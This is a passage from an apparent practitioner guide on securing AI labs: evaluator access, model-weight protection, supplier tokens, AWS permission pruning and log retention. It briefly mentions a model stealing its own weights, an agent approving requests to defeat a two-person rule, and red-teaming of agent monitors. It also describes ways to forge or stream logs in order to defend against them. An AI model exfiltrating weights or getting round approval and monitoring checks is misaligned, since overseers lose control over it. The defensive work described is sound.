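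To end a grant like this, the lab has to close the team's accounts, collect the laptops, revoke open sessions, remove the team from groups and shared documents, and look for credentials that its members created for their own tools. The lab can't take back what they remember, so confidentiality then depends on the evaluator's own rules. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, or even which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename.

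### Comparing evaluators' access by risk

Most evaluators need less access than METR's team has. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares the risks of different kinds of access. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with Google's support, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Some of the ratings appear below, with a dash where the report gives none.

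| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that continues too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | – | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals, including weights | High | – | High | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | – | Medium | High | – |
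| See evaluation data and results | – | Low | High | – |
| Use connected tools and systems | – | – | – | High |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Changing a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an evaluator, or someone with the evaluator's stolen credentials, could remove safety training or plant a hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Sending prompts is among the least dangerous, but someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model, so a forgotten account becomes more useful to a thief the longer it stays open.

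The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The report gives no rating to at least one risk that seems to need one, which is read access that continues too long. A forgotten permission to read weights could let someone copy each new version of a model.

Refusing deep access also limits what evaluators can learn. An evaluator who can only send prompts can try a limited number of them, may misjudge why the model answered as it did, and can't tell whether a company's internal safeguards work. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Someone without inside access could hardly have done this. But granting deep access creates a risk, because an attacker who can't get into the developer's systems may try the evaluator's,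 which could be easier. An attacker obtained one of METR's API keys that same month, although the key worked only for public models.

Developers should match an evaluator's access to the question being tested. An evaluator testing whether a released model refuses dangerous requests only needs to send it prompts. Checking whether the model conceals its reasoning may require reading its internals, which the developer can allow on the developer's own machines for a fixed period. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for having credentials expire automatically, and both sides responsible for checking access regularly and following a termination checklist. They also recommend assessing the evaluator's own security before granting any access.

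Developers are under pressure to give outside evaluators more access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving them "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but doesn't define "sufficient". In 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

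### Who may reach the weights

Expiring access does little to protect model weights, because anyone who has copied them no longer needs access. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Closing the researchers' accounts would not have recovered the weights. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend letting evaluators use weights only inside protected hardware or environments that don't allow exports.

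*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, gave labs a common scale of five security levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind adopted the scale in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended level 2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and level 4 for those able to automate AI research. The levels specify how strong an attacker a lab should withstand, but not which people should have access.

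The security part of the EU's AI code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, requires companies to authorise access to unreleased weights only for people and software that need it, and to audit that access at least every six months. In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that access to the weights of its most capable models required authorisation by two people. A year earlier, OpenAI had described requiring several people to approve access to its research models' weights.

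A two-person rule works best when few people have access. Suppose ten people can open the weights, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If an attacker needs only one account, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the attacker needs two, it falls to 0.4%. But if fifty people have access, the chance with the two-person rule is 8.9%, almost as high as with ten people and no rule.

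This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, but an attacker who controls the identity provider could take both accounts at once. An approver who accepts every request also adds almost no protection, so approvers should see the purpose and duration of each request, and the lab should keep requests rare enough that approvers still read them.

Programs need a different protection, because the servers that run a model have to load its weights without waiting for two people to approve. Anthropic's 2025 announcement also described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the lab time to notice a theft. The model itself might try to steal them, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the security of weights among its barriers against misaligned models, alongside sandboxing and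 reviews of code changes. If an agent can approve requests on a person's behalf, the two-person rule won't stop it, so the lab should require approvals that only a human can give.

### Access held by suppliers

A lab can also give outsiders access through commercial software, without thinking of the suppliers as visitors. Companies connect such software to their customer records, messages and payroll, and the supplier often keeps the credentials for each connection. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens that a chatbot called Drift used to reach its customers' data in Salesforce, a popular system for managing customer records. They copied large amounts of data and searched it for further credentials, including keys to AWS accounts, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Those keys could have let the attackers into a customer's cloud platform.

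A supplier can also expose a lab's material without any attack. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that an Anthropic contractor had left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in further training of the company's models. The report gave no evidence that anyone had misused the folder, but an attacker who found it could have kept reading it until someone noticed.

A lab should keep model weights and research code where no business software can reach them, so that a theft from a supplier can't expose them. This doesn't protect customer records or payroll, because the software needs access to them.

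A supplier's connection needs the same terms as any other exception, including a purpose, a narrow scope and an expiry date. These connections are especially easy to forget because the supplier's staff aren't on the lab's staff list and the connection keeps working after the employee who set it up has left. The lab should also practise cutting suppliers off. If a supplier reports stolen tokens on a Saturday night, whoever is on duty needs to know which connections to close and have the permissions to close them.

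## Auditing and pruning permissions

Every lab has old permissions with no expiry date, such as a role from a finished project, and has to find and remove them. *Pruning* means removing excess permissions from identities that are still in use. It needs more care than deleting an abandoned account, because the person or program has to keep working afterwards.

A lab can work in this order:

1. List every identity and find its owner.
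2. Work out what each one can do, including through other roles.
3. Compare this with what the logs show it doing.
4. Rank the excess permissions by the harm they could do.
5. Remove them in stages and watch for refusals.
6. Keep a quick way to restore anything the work turns out to need.

### Identities, owners and reach

AWS can list the users and roles in an account, but a Hawk deployment also has identities elsewhere. The identity provider holds the researchers' groups, the deployment's settings list the GitHub workflows that may call models, and some people have personal logins to the results database. NCSC New Zealand asks organisations to have a complete view of every user's permissions in each system, including accounts that programs use and staff rarely sign in to.

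An owner is someone who can explain what an identity is for. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* describes the problem with roles that have no owner. A reviewer can see that such a role is unused but can't tell who created it, or whether someone would need it to deploy a cluster in an emergency, so the security team does nothing. Sonrai sells security software and has an interest in finding fault with AWS's tool, but the problem is real. A lab can avoid it by recording an owner and a purpose for each new role. For old roles, it can look up the creator in CloudTrail, if its logs go back far enough, and otherwise ask around.

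It is easier to work out what identities can do by starting from the resources worth protecting. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes an analysis in which the lab selects a resource, such as the transcripts bucket, and AWS determines which identities in the account can reach it under all the applicable policies combined. This finds access granted partly by the identity's policy and partly by the bucket's.

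The lab then has to add the people who can act through those identities. Someone can act through a role by taking it on, by changing the code that runs with it, or by deploying a template that creates another role like it. Suppose an analyst can't open the transcripts bucket but can edit a scoring program that reads it. The analyst could make the program copy the transcripts to a location they can open, so they belong on the list of people who can read the transcripts.

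Some of these routes are hard to guess. When an operator lets people reread their stored exchanges with models, Hawk uses the proxy's traffic log to determine who each exchange belongs to. METR warns that anyone who can write to this log could forge an entry claiming another person's request as their own and then read that exchange, if Hawk hasn't already processed the real entry. It tells operators to treat write access to the log like read access to the stored exchanges. But several of AWS's ready-made policies let a program write to every log in the account, which most administrators would consider harmless.

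### What last-use records show and miss

AWS records when each identity last tried to use each service. According to AWS, these records go back at least 400 days, and new activity appears within four hours. AWS also provides several tools for finding unused permissions, each with different limits.

| Record or tool | How far back it looks |
|---|---|
| Last use of a service | At least 400 days |
| Last use of an individual action | To April 2020 for file storage, April 2021 for three other services and May 2023 for the rest |
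| CloudTrail's searchable event history | 90 days |
| Unused access analyzer | 1 to 365 days, as the lab chooses |
| Unused access findings in Security Hub | 90 days, which the lab can't change |
| Policy generation from CloudTrail logs | Up to 90 days |

AWS has two tools for finding unused access. AWS charges for every user and role that IAM Access Analyzer examines, according to *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. The analyzer ignores permissions newer than the chosen period, so with a period of 90 days it would report nothing about a newcomer who received a copy of a colleague's permissions last month. Security Hub, which collects security warnings, includes similar findings at no extra cost and rechecks them every 24 hours, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. These findings are probably enough for a small lab that already uses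 Security Hub.

The records of individual actions cover management actions, such as creating or deleting a storage bucket, but not file reads. An AI safety lab therefore can't use them to tell whether a researcher who has permission to read the transcripts ever opened one. CloudTrail can record file reads, but only after the lab turns this on, so the lab needs to do that before the period it wants to audit.

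AWS also doesn't record when the permission to pass a role to a service was last used. Because this permission can lead to privilege escalation, the lab has to check it by hand.

Refused attempts count as use, so if hostile code in a runner tries to list the account's secrets and AWS refuses, the runner's role can still appear to use the secrets service. CloudTrail's full logs show whether each request succeeded.

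Finally, the reports cover only the policies attached to an identity, not permissions boundaries, session policies or resource-based policies. A report on the role that Hawk's runners share would therefore combine the activity of every run and show more access than any single run has.

### How often a rarely used permission looks unused

A permission that doesn't appear in the logs may be unnecessary, or the work may require it only occasionally. A simple model shows how likely a lab is to confuse the two.

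Suppose a researcher uses a permission at random times, once every 90 days on average. The chance of no use on a given day is about 89/90, so the chance of no use for *W* days is about (89/90) multiplied by itself *W* times. This is very close to

*e^(−W/90)*

where *e* is about 2.718. The table applies the formula to 20 permissions of this kind, all of which the lab still needs.

| Length of the log | Chance that one permission looks unused | How many of the 20 look unused, on average |
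|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 86% | 17.1 |
| 30 days | 72% | 14.3 |
| 90 days | 37% | 7.4 |
| 180 days | 14% | 2.7 |
| 365 days | 1.7% | 0.3 |

A lab that removed every permission unused for 90 days would therefore remove about seven of the 20 that people still need. Even with a year of logs, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the 20 looks unused, if the permissions are independent.

If a rule removes permissions only after 365 days without use, a researcher who leaves a project keeps the old permissions for a year. A lab can use different periods for different permissions. It can wait a year before removing a harmless one, but it should ask the owner about a dangerous one that has gone unused for a month.

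The model assumes that permissions are used at random, which isn't true of scheduled tasks. Suppose a program exports the lab's results every January. A 90-day log misses the export for about three quarters of the year. A 365-day log always includes it, but the formula gives a 37% chance of missing it. The formula also treats each permission separately. If the export needs five permissions, an audit in July based on 90 days of logs would find all five unused, and removing them would break the export. The lab should look back a little further than its longest regular cycle. AWS's 400-day record of service use covers a yearly task with about a month to spare.

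Usage logs are an even less reliable guide to the permissions needed for recovery, because recovery happens only after something goes wrong. If the results database has never failed, no log, however long, will show anyone restoring it. The same problem applies to rebuilding a project from scratch. *Least Privilege in Practice* (2022), a practitioner's note, recommends starting a new project with administrator access and reducing it once the service works, but warns that rebuilding often requires identity-management permissions that the team has since dropped.

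The lab can tag its recovery roles so that AWS's unused access analyzer ignores them. Somebody then has to review the tagged roles separately, since anyone who can add the tag could hide a role from the audit. A yearly drill that restores a copy of the database is better, because it leaves a recent log entry and shows that the permission still works.

### Policies written from logs

A lab can have a program write a new policy based on what an identity has done, instead of removing unused permissions one by one. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that does this for users and roles. An administrator chooses a user or role and a period of up to 90 days, and the tool drafts a policy from the relevant CloudTrail logs. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*, each draft can draw on at most 100,000 log files and 25 gigabytes of data, so a busy account may need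 a shorter period.

The draft has several of the same limitations as the last-use records. It leaves out the permission to pass roles and doesn't identify individual file actions, so an administrator has to add both. The tool also reads refused requests, so the draft might include something the role was never allowed to do. The tool can't use logs from AWS Control Tower, which supplies METR's CloudTrail record, so a lab with the same setup would need a separate CloudTrail record.

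Most of the evidence on how well this approach works comes from AWS's own staff. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a different tool, which narrows an existing policy instead of writing a new one. They used 11 real roles that colleagues volunteered, each with three months of logs and 65,000 to 322,000 requests. On average, the tool removed 76% of the actions a role's policies allowed, and it cut one role from 235 actions to two.

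They then checked whether the narrower policies would have refused legitimate requests. Policies based on the first half of each role's log would have allowed every request in the second half, for all 11 roles. Policies based on shorter logs were less reliable. One based on the first 10% of a role's log allowed only 62% of all the role's requests. That 62% includes the requests the policy was based on, so it must have refused about 42% of the later ones.

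These are good results, but a three-month test can miss a task that happens once a year. The tool also assumes that future work will resemble past work. In the paper's example, an instructor's first policy lets teaching assistants read and write anywhere in a course's storage, and the tool limits them to the folders for the autumn term. That is sensible, but the assistants would need a new policy in spring. In a lab, a policy based on one project's folders could block access that staff need as soon as the next project starts.

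People are much harder to predict than programs. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) excluded programs because they behaved so consistently that tight policies for them were easy to write. The study analysed 4.7 million events from 38 people at a software company over 16 months. The average active user performed about 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the whole period. The comparison is rough because some people were active for only part of that time, but one month of logs evidently misses much of what people do.

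In general, longer logs led to fewer wrong refusals but more excess permissions. The method used to write the rules mattered more than the length of the logs. One method allowed each user only what that user had done before. Another found broader patterns in details such as the type of action and where a request came from. With 30 days of logs, the second method allowed more of the legitimate requests than the first did with 120.

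*Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) explains that logs provide only a lower bound on what people are entitled to do. Yeboah-Duako and Datta likewise criticize policies based on logs, because a log can't show code that never ran. Reviewing the code isn't enough either, since AWS found 36 actions in its deployment logs that its review had missed. For programs, a lab should use both methods and keep any permission that either one supports. For researchers, it's better to use logs to choose which permissions to ask about.

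### Ranking the excess by possible harm

A lab should review permissions in order of the damage they could do, which the time since last use does not reliably indicate. It should begin with permissions that an identity could use to gain others, then review those that expose confidential material, change results or switch off logs. It should also consider who is likely to misuse the identity, because the same permission is more dangerous in a runner that executes strangers' code than in an account protected by a hardware key.

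Suppose an audit finds these unused permissions:

| Unused permission | Who has it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit any role's policies | A workflow that publishes tasks | Remove it today, because anyone who controls the workflow can become an administrator |
| Read private models' transcripts | A researcher who changed teams | Ask the researcher, and remove it this week unless there is a reason to keep it |
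| Write to every log in the account | An old scoring program | Limit it to the program's own log |
| Restore the results database | The recovery role | Keep it, but make the role difficult to enter |
| List the names of storage folders | 40 programs | Leave it until someone next edits their policies |

The last row may contain more permissions than the others combined. A lab that started pruning there would quickly reduce its total but would be hardly any safer.

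### Removing permissions in stages

Hawk is a good model for the next step because it can count the requests a new rule would refuse before the rule takes effect. Until an operator makes job tokens compulsory, the token broker counts every request with a missing or wrong token, and a chart shows the counts by reason. After the operator turns the rule on, refusals begin when runners next renew their credentials.

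The reasons are as useful as the total. METR says that a steady count of "error" reasons usually means the broker is misconfigured, not that runners are misbehaving. An operator who enforced the rule without checking the reasons could therefore interrupt legitimate runs.

METR uses the same approach for its ban on tools that run on a model provider's machines. Before turning on the ban, operators search the proxy's log for the line that marks each request the ban would have rejected. They can then warn the researchers whose runs would fail, or exempt those runs.

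For ordinary AWS permissions, a lab can do something similar by checking past requests against the proposed policy. If the new policy would have refused any of last quarter's successful requests, the lab should find out what they were for. When none remain, the lab can block the permission without deleting it. One version of D'Antoni and colleagues' tool does this by taking a list of requests the lab no longer wants to allow and adding one narrow deny rule, leaving the original policy unchanged. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) also adds a restrictive policy on top of the existing ones, because editing complicated policies could introduce mistakes.

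A deny rule added over an existing permission is also easy to reverse. If a scoring program fails at night, the engineer on duty can restore its previous permissions by deleting the rule. The engineer needs permission to delete it, but the people whose access it restricts shouldn't have that permission. After a full cycle of the work, perhaps three months for a monitoring program and a year for one that produces annual reports, the lab should delete the underlying permission and then the deny rule. Otherwise, anyone who later removes the rule will restore all the old access.

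Operators should keep looking for refusals well after the day of a change, because some don't appear until someone resumes an old run. For example, if an operator makes Hawk refuse code from branches, Hawk also checks the saved settings of any old run that someone resumes, so a run that started before the rule can fail weeks later. The ban on provider tools doesn't affect a run in progress until someone resumes it, and turning off the ban doesn't restore the tools to that run either.

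After narrowing a monitor's permissions, a lab should check that the monitor is still scoring actions, for example by running a short test evaluation with an action it ought to flag. The lab shouldn't rely on complaints, because a monitor may fail without anyone complaining.

Operators need a fast way to reverse a change, and they should know its side effects. Some of Hawk's rules have switches that take effect in about ten seconds without a new deployment. But for ten minutes after a change, an operator can reverse it only by cancelling it, which returns every switch to its previous value, so it is safer to change one switch at a time. When an operator uses the command line, any switch missing from the submitted file resets to its default, which could turn off a protection by accident.

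### Keeping and protecting the logs

An audit can only go back as far as the logs do, and Hawk's default settings keep some logs much longer than others.

| Log | What it shows | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|---|
| API server | Who opened or downloaded which results | 14 days |
| Token broker | Who asked for credentials, and for which run | 14 days |
| Proxy traffic | Who called which model | No limit |
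| Results database | Who ran which queries, if the operator turns on auditing | No limit |
| CloudTrail | Requests to the AWS account | The lab sets this up separately |
| Network traffic | Which machines connected to each other | The lab sets this up separately |

With these settings, a lab could check whether a researcher has called a private model in the past year, but not whether they have read its transcripts through Hawk in the past month. If someone uses a permission once in 90 days, a 14-day log will miss that use 86% of the time. Operators can keep the log for longer by changing one setting, and 400 days would match AWS's own records. They have to make the change before the audit, because it doesn't restore entries that have already been deleted. METR keeps its record of network traffic for 365 days.

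Hawk's API server logs when it issues a temporary download link, but not whether anyone uses it. The log also distinguishes requests made by a person from those a restricted run made on that person's behalf. An auditor who combined the two might conclude that a researcher needs access that only the run was using.

Logs need protection too, because they show who works on what. METR's tests ruled out protecting the database log with a policy on the log or an encryption key, so the remaining options are deny rules on identities or an organisation-wide rule. These rules must block fetching query results as well as running queries, or someone could read the log through a colleague's search.

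A person could also get around all these denials by having AWS stream new log entries to another account. METR therefore tells operators to also deny the actions that set up streaming, both from a single log and for the whole account. The account-wide denial has to apply to every log, because AWS provides no way to limit it to one. In METR's own production account, the rules against reading apply to everyone except the emergency identities, and an organisation-wide rule forbids streaming from individual logs.

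Such strict rules make auditing harder, since the person who reviews database access can't read the log of that access. A lab could have a small program read the log and report only the date each login was last used. The lab would then need to protect that program's role, as well as the role that AWS's policy generation tool uses to read CloudTrail.

### When people review access

Logs can't show whether someone still has a good reason to use a permission, so people have to check. NCSC New Zealand asks organisations to review users regularly, but its guidance gives no figures on how much excess access such reviews find.

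Reviewers may simply approve everything. If each of ten people in a lab has built up 144 permissions over two years, the list to review has 1,440 lines. At 15 seconds a line, a proper review would take six hours. A manager who sets aside one hour has two and a half seconds for each line, which isn't enough time to find out what a permission does. Approval is also safer for the manager, since only a wrong removal brings complaints.

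Users approve 93% of the permission prompts from Anthropic's coding agent, but you can't tell from a high approval rate how many approvals were careless. A lab has the same problem when it judges its own access reviews, because a reviewer who approves every entry may have read them all.

A lab can test whether reviewers read the permission lists they approve by adding a few permissions, say five, that nobody needs. These entries can be fictional, so the test creates no real access. A reviewer who normally notices half of such entries has only about a 3% chance of missing all five, so a reviewer who approves them all is probably not reading the list.

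Shorter, more specific questions should help reviewers more than reminders to be careful. "Have you needed to read this private model's transcripts since June?" is easier to answer than a line that names an AWS action. The lab can also make access expire by default, so that permissions lapse if a busy reviewer does nothing. Monitors and recovery roles should be exempt from expiry.

### A schedule for a ten-person lab

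A lab of ten people probably has no full-time security staff, so it should automate what it can and review access when something changes. For example, AWS suggests reviewing deployment permissions after each upgrade of its Cloud Development Kit, because new versions may need different ones. The times below are estimates for a lab with one evaluation platform.

| When | What the lab does |
|---|---|
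| Automatically | Ends administrator sessions after a few hours and membership of private projects after 90 days, unless someone renews it |
| Every week, 15 minutes | Looks at refusals, alarms and any use of emergency access |
| When someone leaves or changes project | Removes their groups, ends their sessions and finds new owners for their programs, on the same day |
| After an upgrade or rebuild | Checks new roles, and makes sure that the rules it had turned on are still on |
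| After an incident or a new supplier connection | Works out again who can reach the material involved |
| Every three months, one hour | Asks owners to renew or give up their most dangerous permissions |
| Every year, one day | Lists all identities, looks back 400 days and practises restoring the database |

The check after a rebuild matters on Hawk because recreating the store that holds its switches resets them all to their defaults. If a lab had set Hawk to reject code from branches, Hawk would go back to only warning about it.

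A lab of ten people can't always separate duties fully, but no one should be the only reviewer of their own access. The director may also have administrator rights only because they founded the lab. Instead of these rights, NCSC New Zealand suggests giving senior managers alerts and reports on administrators' actions, so they can supervise administrators without having the same power.

To see whether all this is working, the lab should measure what its identities could do in the worst case. It can count how many people and programs, directly or through another identity, can:

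- read private models' transcripts
- change or delete results
- obtain a model provider's key
- create a role without a boundary
- switch off or alter the logs

It can also record the total time anyone held full power each month and how long it takes to revoke someone's access in a drill.

These measures can change very differently from the total number of permissions. Suppose the lab removes 500 unused permissions to list folder names. The total falls sharply, but none of the five counts changes. The lab then limits who can edit the scoring program, which can read private transcripts. Of the ten researchers who could edit it, only the two who maintain it still can. If the other eight had no other way to read the transcripts, the first count falls by eight, although each of them lost only one permission.

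Some counts should stay above zero. Somebody has to be able to correct a wrong score, and at least two people need access to the emergency role in case one is unavailable. For each count, the lab can list the people it expects and investigate if anyone else appears.
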